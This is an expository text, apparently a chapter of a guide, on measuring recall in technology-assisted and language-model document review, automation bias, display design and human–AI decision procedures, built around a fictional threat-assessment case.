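1. The reader supplies one or more relevant documents, or writes a description of what to look for.
2. The software ranks the whole collection by similarity to them.
3. The reader marks the documents at the top of the list.
4. The software learns from the new marks and ranks the rest again.
5. The reader repeats the last two steps until relevant documents have become rare.

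The reader spends most of the time on documents that are likely to be relevant, and every decision improves the ranking. But the software may keep finding more of what it has already found. If the team starts with messages about the rifle, those about the member's movements may stay near the bottom. Starting with several kinds of message helps, and the team can write an example of any kind it lacks.

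The best-known evidence for technology-assisted review is a 2011 paper by Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist. They used results from a 2009 exercise in which teams searched a company's emails for documents relevant to mock legal requests. On five requests, the technology-assisted searches had an average recall of 77% and precision of 85%. Manual review by law students and professional reviewers had an average recall of 59% and precision of 32%. The technology-assisted searches required people to read only about 2% of the collection.

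Between 0.3% and 1.5% of the 569,034 emails were relevant, so the result applies to collections in which relevant material is scarce. But Grossman and Cormack had selected two of the most successful teams, one of which was Cormack's own. The comparison can support little more than the claim in their title that technology-assisted review "can be" better than exhaustive manual review.

A court approved the practice the next year, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. Judge Andrew Peck's opinion was the first to approve it, according to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the approval as depending on a reasonable process, quality control and proportionality. Proportionality means that the cost of a search should bear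 some relation to what is at stake. The defendant had proposed to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, but Peck would not accept a cut-off before anyone had seen how many relevant documents ranked below it.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model doesn't need a training sample. Lawyers write instructions that describe the case and what counts as relevant, and the model uses them to classify each document. People disagree about whether this works better than the older methods.

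In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two Relativity products, a language model (aiR) and older learning software (RAL). Both searched 45,004 documents from the litigation over opioid painkillers. An expert judged a random 1,000 of the documents and found 73 relevant. By the expert's judgements, aiR had found 88% of the relevant documents and RAL had found 64%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two figures measured different things. With the older software, a document counted as found only if a team of contract lawyers also marked it relevant. With the language model, the software's selection was final. When they applied the same rule to both tools, the older software did slightly better:

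| Recall, by the expert's judgements | Contract lawyers make the final decision | Software makes the final decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older learning software | 64% | 97% |
| Language model | 60% | 88% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the older software had put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, about three quarters of the collection. A version of active learning that needed only 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions did about as well as the language model. It also let the user choose any balance between recall and precision, while the language model's categories allowed only two workable cut-offs.

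Cormack and Grossman developed the active-learning methods that do so well in their analysis. The analysis covers only one lawsuit and one set of instructions, which Redgrave keeps confidential. Opioid litigation is so widely reported that the language model may have had an unusual advantage. The language model's 88% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 78% to 94%, because there were only 73 relevant documents.

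For a hybrid arrangement, the difference between the columns matters more than the difference between the products, because a person who checks every flag can reject correct ones. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no software could have achieved recall above 64% if they made the final decision.

The expert was not necessarily right each time. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number marked by at least one. Overlap was 0.32 between the expert and the contract lawyers, and ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 for professional reviewers in earlier studies. Even a single expert who judged the same records twice reached only 0.60 to 0.81. On its stricter setting, the language model had an overlap of 0.42 with the expert, somewhat higher than the contract lawyers'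 overlap.

Courts have started to accept language models in this role. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in the summer of 2026, the company narrowed its files with 25 search strings and then let aiR make the final relevance decisions, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs wanted the company to drop the keyword stage and disclose how much the software had missed. The judge refused both requests, noting that other courts had accepted keyword filtering as reasonable and proportionate, that the plaintiffs had never argued that the strings were too narrow, and that banning the filtering would substantially burden the company. As for the missed documents, the company had already disclosed what an earlier order required, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what it produced.

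The plaintiffs still had reason to worry about the keyword stage. If a keyword search keeps 80% of the relevant documents and a language model finds 90% of those, the two together find only 72%. Checking only the documents that the model rejected would miss the larger loss, the 20% that the keyword search had already excluded. Any test of a multi-stage search has to sample from the documents excluded at every stage.

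Other courts have required more openness. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that no more than two days after *Schulte*, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that Uber's own reviewers had marked irrelevant. Earlier, in 2025, a court had let Uber review samples of the social media posts of people suing it and dispute their lawyers' decisions about what was relevant, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

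The man who wrote the 6,000 messages has no lawyer sampling the team's rejected pile. The team has to do this itself.

### Estimating what was missed

The usual check for missed documents is an elusion test. People read a random sample of the unflagged documents, count the relevant ones and estimate from that how many the full unflagged set contains.

Suppose a collection has 50,000 documents. The software flags 1,500, and people read them all and find 400 relevant. They then read a random 1,500 of the 48,500 unflagged documents and find 3 relevant.

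- elusion rate = 3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2%
- number missed = 0.2% × 48,500 = 97
- recall = 400 ÷ (400 + 97) = about 80%

A small elusion rate can still mean many missed documents when it applies to a very large pile. The estimate of 97 is also rough because it depends on only three relevant documents in the sample. By chance, the sample could have contained three if the pile held as few as 20 or as many as 283. This 95% interval for the number missed puts recall between 59% and 95%, so the search may have been excellent or may have missed about four in ten relevant documents.

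A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. If the elusion rate stayed at 0.2%, the results would look like this:

| Unflagged documents read | Relevant ones found | 95% interval for number missed | 95% interval for recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,500 | 3 | 20 to 283 | 59% to 95% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 36 to 211 | 65% to 92% |
| 6,000 | 12 | 50 to 169 | 70% to 89% |

People would have to read roughly 13,500 documents, more than a quarter of the collection, to estimate recall to within about five percentage points.

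Using the software's ranking is usually better. Suppose people read the 5,000 unflagged documents with the highest scores and find 80 more relevant ones. They then read a random 1,500 of the remaining 43,500 and find none. When a random sample contains no relevant documents, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size. Here that limit is 0.2%, or 87 documents, so recall is at least 480 ÷ (480 + 87), about 85%. People have read 6,500 documents, only slightly more than in the last row of the table, and have found 80 relevant ones instead of 12. If the ranking is poor, the 5,000 will contain few relevant documents and the final sample will probably contain some, which reveals the problem.

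All these figures depend on the people reading the sample recognising relevant documents. If they overlooked them as often as Redgrave's contract lawyers did, the sample would contain four or five relevant documents rather than the three they found, and estimated recall would drop from 80% to about 73%. Having two people read the sample independently helps, because so few documents determine the result.

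An elusion rate means little without the base rate. In *James v. Cerebras*, a California case, the parties agreed in July 2026 to disclose all the instructions they gave their AI tools and to sample the documents the tools rejected. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the parties expected an elusion rate of no more than 3% and set the sample size for 95% confidence with a margin of error of ±2 percentage points.

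In the worked example, a 3% elusion rate would mean 1,455 missed documents and a recall of 22%. A program that flagged nothing would also meet the limit, with an elusion rate of about 1%, because only about 1% of the 50,000 documents are relevant. The limit is much stricter when relevant documents are common. If 15,000 of the 50,000 were relevant and the software flagged 15,000, a 3% elusion rate would correspond to a recall of 93%. A two-point margin has a similar weakness, since it is ten times the elusion rate in the example.

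### Why most flags are false

The obvious way to miss less is to flag more. When relevant material is rare, nearly all the extra flags will be false, because even a small error rate applies to an enormous number of irrelevant documents:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

In the fraud investigation, where the base rate was 0.13%, even a detector that was good by most standards, finding 90% of the evidence and wrongly flagging only 1% of everything else, would have a precision of about 10%. It would flag 2,446 pieces of evidence and 21,415 irrelevant texts. One investigator reading one flagged text a minute would need about ten working weeks, nine of them spent on false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11%. The true base rate may be higher than 0.13%, since the 2,718 pieces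 include only the evidence that investigators found.

Small improvements in the false alarm rate can therefore save a lot of work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Older tools compare images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, while this classifier is meant to find new ones. In a test on images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive, which follows from finding roughly the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

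Doubling precision does not make it high. Imagine ten million uploads, of which 1,000 are abusive, and an old tool that finds 900 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| Invented example | Images flagged | Abusive images among them | Precision | Review time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old tool | 10,899 | 900 | 8% | 91 hours |
| New tool, with 48% fewer flags | 5,667 | 900 | 16% | 47 hours |

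Reviewers would save 44 hours, but five in six flags would still be false. The time saved also matters because looking at large numbers of such images can harm investigators' mental health.

Companies that tried the classifier early reported quite different results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are compatible because the first covers only the flags the classifier was surest about, the second counts bans instead of confirmed images, and the two companies may receive very different uploads. Another company considering the classifier would have to measure precision on its own images. It would need reviewers in any case, because OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review and report flagged content, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop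 and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

Finding "roughly the same number" of abusive images as the old tool does not measure how many both tools missed. To estimate that, OpenAI needed images already known to be abusive, and it had access to some from past cases through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US charity. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out a large disparity in the published results. The classifier's main signal caught about 61% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Out of 1,000 abusive images in each group, it would miss about 387 of those tagged as Black and between 97 and 155 in each of the other groups.

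An ordinary elusion test would probably not detect this, because three relevant documents in a sample are too few to divide by group. A team that suspects such a gap has to test each group on material whose correct labels it already knows. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing its figures. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish theirs, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers are better or worse.

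### When to stop

Searchers use several kinds of rule to decide that they have read enough:

| Rule | The search stops when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | People have read a set number of documents | The number may have no connection with how many relevant documents remain |
| Falling yield | Few of the latest documents are relevant | The software may have ranked a whole type of relevant document near the bottom |
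| Elusion limit | The elusion rate in a sample is below a set figure | A low limit is easy to meet when relevant documents are rare |
| Recall target | A sample shows that recall is probably above a set figure | Proving a high recall takes a great deal of reading |

Cormack and Grossman favour tracking how often reviewers using active learning still find relevant documents, and weighing that against the cost of continuing. This is a sensible way to decide whether further reading is worthwhile, but a run of irrelevant documents is weak evidence that no relevant ones remain. In the worked example, 0.2% of the unflagged documents were relevant, so someone reading them in random order would find nothing relevant in the first 200 about two thirds of the time.

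Stopping at a recall target requires more evidence. In 2020, Max Callaghan and Finn Müller-Hansen proposed a stopping rule based on such a target for systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a research question. The searcher calculates how likely the latest results would be if recall were still below the target, and stops only when that likelihood is below 5%.

Applied to the 400 relevant documents and the pile of 48,500, the rule shows how quickly the cost rises. This is how many unflagged documents someone would have to read at random, without finding a single relevant one, to support each claim:

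| Claim | Documents to read |
|---|---:|
| Recall is at least 80% | 1,400 |
| Recall is at least 95% | 6,200 |
| Recall is at least 99% | 22,000 |
| The search missed nothing | 46,000 |

The right recall target depends on how much harm a missed document could cause. In a 2018 order in a price-fixing case against chicken producers, a US court described an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. It added that adequacy also depends on the number and nature of the documents missed. Recall in that range can be reasonable in a lawsuit. A price-fixing scheme may leave traces in hundreds of emails, so missing a quarter of them need not change the conclusion, and the two sides are arguing about money.

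Systematic reviewers expect a more complete search, since one missing trial can change the conclusion about a treatment. Traditionally, two people screen each study independently. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, also uses a classifier to discard records that are very unlikely to be randomised trials. Its developers set it to aim for 99% recall and reported in 2021 that it had kept 99.5% of more than 40,000 trials from earlier Cochrane reviews. In a joint statement in 2025, Cochrane and three similar organisations accepted the use of AI in reviews, provided that reviewers remain responsible for the result, can show that the AI does not make the work less rigorous, and report any use in which it makes or suggests judgements.

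Missed messages can matter even more in threat assessment. Recall weights every relevant message equally, so it can be 80% whether the software misses only repeated complaints or also misses the question about the side door. If the software misses messages at random, it has a one in five chance of missing that question. If the assessment depends on three such messages, the chance of finding them all is only about half. The real odds are probably worse, because someone hiding his intentions will write indirectly, and indirect messages are the hardest to find.

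A sample of the unflagged messages can easily miss a single crucial one. If exactly one of the 5,640 unflagged messages asks about the door, a random sample of 1,500 has a 27% chance of including it. An elusion test can therefore reveal a bad search, but it cannot rule out that the search missed something important.

A second search that works differently gives better protection against missed messages. If the first was a language model with a coding guide, the second could be a plain keyword search for places, times and the names of the member's staff. The two searches also give a rough estimate of the total. If one finds 48 relevant messages, the other finds 45, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 48 × 45 ÷ 40 = 54. Together the searches have found 53 messages, one fewer than the estimate. But the formula assumes that the searches miss messages independently. Both will tend to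 miss the cryptic ones, so the true total is probably higher.

For the man with the pension grievance, the team should follow a simpler rule and read the whole file. This takes about twenty hours, or less than seven for each of the three assessors, and they have until Friday. They should start with the messages the software ranks highest, so that they see the messages about the rifle and the side door on Monday afternoon. A unit that receives forty such files a day cannot read everything. It could read in full the messages from the last few weeks and any that mention a place, a date or a weapon, use two different searches on the rest, and record in the assessment which messages nobody has read.

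## Showing the measurements without steering the judgement

On Monday afternoon the three assessors start with the messages the software ranks highest, which are about the rifle and the side door. The messages about Sunday lunches with the brother match none of the risk indicators, so they are near the bottom of the list. By the time anyone reaches them, perhaps on Wednesday, the team may have made up its mind about the man. The order of reading would then have influenced the conclusion, even if every measurement was correct. A red label or a score of 74 at the top of the screen could influence it even more.

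### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong output, such as a threat label on a pasted news report, and errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a real threat because the software did not flag it. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. The two biases overlap because a machine's suggestion is often the first thing a person sees.

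The most recent of the main experiments showed physicians a language model's answer with the passages it cited, a display that many designers would consider good practice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

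Physicians were more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a passage supported the model's wrong one. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians who thought that none of the passages supported the model kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one passage did kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. But the team could easily make the same mistake if the screen shows "Owns a rifle" above the passage "My brother sold his rifle", which is about the right subject but doesn't establish the claim.

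How common harmful changes appear depends on the denominator. The 23 answers that went from right to wrong are 3% of all 736. But in the 48 cases where the physician was at first right and the model was wrong, 17 physicians (35%) gave up the right answer. People have few chances to be misled by a system that is usually right, so a low overall rate of harmful changes is poor evidence that they would notice its mistakes.

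The same caution applies to the rate of about 7% that Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The 7% is the rate at which wrong advice from the AI led experts to abandon a correct first estimate. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. On average, the AI improved the experts' estimates, and more experienced experts relied on it less.

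A common measure of anchoring is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Suppose an assessor privately puts the man's risk at 30 out of 100, sees the software's score of 74 and settles on 54. The weight is (54 − 30) ÷ (74 − 30), or 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk gave an AI system's advice an average weight of about 0.54. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final judgement nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure.

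Moving halfway towards advice is reasonable if the adviser is independent and about as good as you are. In a team, though, everyone moves towards the same number. A second assessor who starts at 60 and gives the score the same weight ends up at about 68. The two assessors were 30 points apart and are now 14 apart, although neither has learned anything about the man except his score. Their agreement looks like confirmation, but most of it comes from the software's score.

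The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The product did not exist, and a real one might be wrong less often.

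Routine work may also differ from experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. This is reassuring about the average consultation, but the comparison could not detect a few physicians adopting a few bad suggestions, the kind of error that matters most in threat assessment.

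In most of these experiments, the machine answered the whole question, for example by giving a diagnosis, whereas a count of messages that mention rifles doesn't include a recommendation about what to do. The results therefore apply most directly to a risk score, somewhat less to a label such as "fixation: present", and least to a plain list of passages.

### What to put on the screen

Software can present the same findings in several ways. The more reading a display saves, the more decisions it makes on the assessor's behalf:

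| What the assessor sees | What it saves | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages, with the messages before and after | Searching the file | How typical the passages are of the whole file |
| A rating for each indicator, with evidence for and against | Most of the reading and sorting | How close the call was, and anything not on the list |
| A written summary | Nearly all the reading | The man's own wording, and whatever the software left out |
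| A colour for each indicator | Deciding where to look first | How far the case is from the cut-off |
| A total score | Comparing one case with another | Which findings produced the score, and how much each one counted |

*Assessing Regulatory Risk in Personal Financial Advice Documents* (Sherchan, Harris and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot with an Australian regulator in which IBM software rated financial advice documents red, amber or green on each of six indicators. One indicator was whether a client had too little money for a self-managed pension fund, which is rarely worthwhile below about 200,000 Australian dollars. The auditors preferred to see every balance the software had found rather than a simple yes or no, because a document often listed several, for instance for different funds or with and without fees. Balances between 200,000 and 250,000 dollars also left room for judgement,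 since the right rating could depend on the client's other circumstances. A yes-or-no flag would have treated a client with 201,000 dollars like one with 900,000 rather than like one with 199,000.

Another indicator changed from a judgement into a measurement. The original question was whether the adviser had considered adequate insurance for the client, but nobody could define "adequate" precisely enough for software. The developers replaced this question with one about whether the document recommended insurance, postponed the subject, excluded it or didn't mention it. Auditors could then decide whether that was good enough for the client.

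The overall colour was harder to keep neutral. Some indicators were important enough that a red rating on any one should make the whole document red, and their importance could vary with the client's circumstances. Setting the overall colour therefore meant combining the ratings by weighing their importance. The spreadsheet showed the separate ratings beside the overall one. In a later version of the software, auditors could open any rating, see the original document next to it, correct the software's reading and record why. Sherchan and colleagues describe these features but do not test whether auditors made better decisions with them.

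Summaries are convenient but need caution, because an accurate summary can still omit important facts. Every word of "The man has a long-standing grievance, has access to a rifle and has enquired about the member's movements" could be accurate. But it leaves out that the enquiry was a single question and that the rifle came up in connection with hunting, and it doesn't mention the brother. A reader who checked the cited passages wouldn't learn about the brother either, because the citations cover only what the summary includes.

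### Showing what is not there

Most displays list what the software found. The assessor also needs to know what it looked for and did not find, since the absence of planning may matter as much as the presence of anger. When an indicator is missing from a screen that shows only positive findings, the assessor cannot tell whether the software checked for it.

Acklin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to code each TRAP-18 indicator as present, absent or unknown, and to give evidence and a justification for each code. This is a good basic layout, but their instructions also told the model to code an indicator as absent if the evidence was not clear. An "absent" could therefore mean that the file contradicted the indicator, that it contained nothing relevant, or that it contained something ambiguous. A team should keep these apart. For the man with the pension grievance, part of the screen might look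 like this (the details are invented):

| Indicator | Evidence for | Evidence against | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a firearm | 31 messages mention a rifle | One says that his brother keeps it | Whole file |
| Interest in reaching the member | One question about the side door | None found | Whole file; found 8 of 10 test messages |
| Date or place for an attack | None found | None found | Whole file; found 8 of 10 test messages |
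| Telling a friend about a plan | Unknown | Unknown | Not searchable, since the file contains only messages to the office |

How reassuring it is when the software doesn't find an indicator depends on the last column. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the messages names a date or place for an attack. If the software would find such a message 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance to (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90), or about 2%. If it would find the message only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%. An unsuccessful search for the indicator in the last row doesn't change the chance that it is present, however many messages the software reads.

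In some files, missing information is itself a sign of risk. The Australian auditors treated a missing cash flow analysis as a high risk because an adviser is supposed to provide one. Nobody expects an angry constituent to write about his plans, so not mentioning them is much weaker evidence of higher or lower risk.

### Whether explanations and forced checks help

Developers often hope explanations will make people notice a machine's mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) with 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

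Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw little or no explanation. The ranked list of diagnoses, which resembles the way doctors are trained to think, gave no clear benefit over working alone. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when a wrong diagnosis came with little or no explanation.

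It is less clear that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its advice in 30.4% of cases, about as often as those who saw almost none. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a bare diagnosis (75%) or put one at the top of a list (65%), so some of the advantage of showing the reasoning may have come from better advice. The advantage remained after adjusting for this, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

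Other results are also mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

Presenting arguments for both possible answers may work better than defending one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. All of them could consult a language model that answered three in four questions correctly, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall, and their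 stated confidence matched their accuracy less well. The participants were not experts, and the model was much weaker than current ones. Showing a threat assessment team the evidence for and against an indicator may therefore help it avoid an occasional serious error without improving its average accuracy.

A forced check is a step that a person must complete before accepting the output. Chanda and colleagues recommend testing such checks, although their own experiment already included one. Physicians had to rate every passage before they could revise an answer. In 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a passage supported a wrong answer, they still gave up the right one. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online to verify them and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

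The wording of the check may be part of the problem. Asking "Does this passage support the finding?" encourages the assessor to look for a match. To answer "Whose rifle is it, and where is it now?", the assessor has to read the surrounding messages as well as the highlighted word. None of these experiments tested questions like the second, so a team that uses them should plant a few known errors and count how many its assessors catch.

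### Who looks first

The software can show its findings before the assessor forms a view, or the assessor can commit to an answer first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared these two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians using ordinary reference sources, who averaged 75%.

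On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better than the other group. This result counts against a rule that people should always judge first. The group probably did better because the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so being anchored to it did little harm. Showing the AI's answer first can therefore help when a team knows that the software is better at the task, but a team doesn't know this about a score for dangerousness.

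Answering first also leaves a record of the assessor's own judgement. Everett and colleagues had the physicians' earlier answers, so they could tell that the AI's second opinion improved the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. If the assessor sees the machine's codes from the start, nobody can later work out whether the codes influenced the assessor's judgement.

The assessor's opinion can also influence the software. In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering their answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. Software that receives the assessor's opinion may repeat it back as a second opinion. Keeping the opinion out of the software's input prevents this, but an instruction to ignore it may not be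 enough.

Acklin and colleagues propose a procedure in which the person goes first. It has five steps:

1. The assessor reads the case material and codes every indicator according to the manual.
2. The assessor gives the model the teaching guide, the anonymised case material and explicit instructions.
3. The assessor compares the two sets of codes and identifies where they agree and disagree.
4. The assessor runs the model several more times to see whether its codes are stable.
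5. The assessor weighs the model's results and reaches the final judgement, with reasons.

They also suggest asking the model for alternative explanations of the case and for evidence that contradicts the assessor's view. This could be the most valuable part, because people are bad at looking for such evidence themselves.

The procedure is sensible but untested, as Acklin and colleagues did not compare assessors who followed it with assessors who worked in another order. It would be better to do the fourth step before the third. Otherwise the assessor compares their codes with those from a single run, which may include a code that the model would not repeat. The procedure saves no time, because the assessor still does all the reading and coding, but it adds a second set of codes for a few minutes' computing.

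A unit with forty files a day does not have time to do that for every case. Its assessors can still hide the labels and scores, then read and code the passages the software selects before revealing the software's codes. The team with the pension case can look at the most urgent messages on Monday and read the rest in date order, so that they read about the brother at the point when he appeared in the man's life rather than after everything else.

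### Independent answers and a tie-break

If the person and the machine answer without seeing each other's work, there has to be a rule for resolving disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a method in which their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person answers independently, and that answer is final.

They compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the machine's advice and decides. They used 10 existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The tie-break method was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-break, depending on the dataset. In 16 further comparisons with advice that came with an explanation, the tie-break method did better in 11,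 about the same in 2 and worse in 3. The three worse results came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were barely more accurate than chance.

People who had already formed an opinion tended to keep it. When correct advice from the machine contradicted them, they accepted it only 34% of the time, while independent tie-breakers sided with the machine in 71% of such cases. This stubbornness helped when the machine was wrong. People then kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the machine's answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead a machine are often hard for people too.

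The tie-break method was 10.4 points more accurate than advice-taking when the machine was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the machine was right in 77% of cases. The comparison also slightly favours the tie-break method, because it uses a second person in disputed cases and advice-taking never does. Berger and colleagues calculated the results by pairing decisions that people had already made, so they did not test the method in an organisation working under pressure.

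A simple formula gives the expected accuracy. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer is correct if the first person and the machine are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy = (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.826

The first person and the machine disagree in (0.7 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 38% of cases. The combination is right 82.6% of the time, more often than any of its members alone.

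Errors are rarely independent, since everyone reads the same ambiguous message. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), also by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, extends the formula to correlated errors. If the first person's errors overlap moderately with those of the machine and of the second person (a kappa of 0.3 in each case), the results change like this:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
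|---|---:|---:|
| Final answer correct | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| Cases that need a tie-break | 38% | 27% |
| First person and machine both wrong | 6% | 12% |

The combination is now worse than the machine alone, which is right 80% of the time. This matches the results for the six datasets the paper analyses, where the method beat a majority vote of three people but never the machine. The fall in tie-breaks is also misleading, because a manager would see fewer disputes and less work for the second person even though unreviewed errors had doubled.

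Single indicators suit this method well because they have yes-or-no answers that people can check. Take the TRAP-18 case that Acklin and colleagues coded. If the psychologist and GPT-4o had coded the file first, the linguist would have had to code only the 2 of 18 indicators on which they disagreed. If the linguist and GPT-4o had gone first, the psychologist would have had to code 4. The final codes would have been the same either way, since two votes out of three decide each indicator.

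But if the psychologist had gone first, the linguist would never have seen "dependence on a virtual community" or "failure of intimate pair bond", because the psychologist and the model agreed on both. The two experts' disagreement on these indicators would have been missed. The second person should therefore also code a random sample of the indicators on which the first person and the model agree.

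The team can make the method more cautious for dangerous indicators by setting the software to flag a possible weapon or a question about the member's movements on slight evidence. If the first assessor marks such an indicator "absent", that will then usually count as a disagreement, and a second assessor will check it. This adds time, but a false alarm about a side door takes only a minute to dismiss.

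A tie-break is poorly suited to the overall judgement of risk. The software would first have to combine the indicators into a verdict, and there are too few attacks to tell whether that verdict would be right 80% of the time or 50%. If it agreed with a single assessor, the judgement would also be settled before the other two had given an opinion. The method also can't recover anything that both the software and the first assessor overlook. If both miss "I suppose you'll slip out the back again", there is no disagreement to resolve, so at least one of the other assessors should read the file without seeing either set of codes.

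## Making the final decision

By Thursday morning the three assessors have read the file, coded the indicators and settled their disagreements about individual messages. The member speaks on Friday, so someone must now choose between the conversation with the brother, the police visit, the officer at the side door and doing nothing. If that person only approves the software's recommendation, the software in effect determines the choice, and nobody on the team will be able to explain it.

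### What the assessors have to do

A decision belongs to the assessors if they could have reached a different one and can say why they didn't. In the pension case, their record might look like this (the details are invented):

| Step | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Read the underlying material | All three read the question about the side door and the 31 messages about the rifle, with the messages around them |
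| Look for what the software could not see | The file contains only messages to the office. The receptionist remembers him coming in once, in March, and leaving politely |
| Consider other explanations | He may want to plead his case to the member after the meeting |
| Set out how harm might come about | He collects the rifle from his brother and waits at the side door; or he comes unarmed and loses his temper; or he harms himself |
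| Decide | Speak to the brother today, put an officer at the side door on Friday, no police visit yet |
| Say what would change the decision | If the brother no longer has the rifle, police visit the man before the meeting |

Good software makes the second step easy to neglect, because a thorough search of 6,000 messages can feel like a thorough investigation of the man. The messages contain only what he chose to send to one office. The receptionist and the brother may know things that no message mentions.

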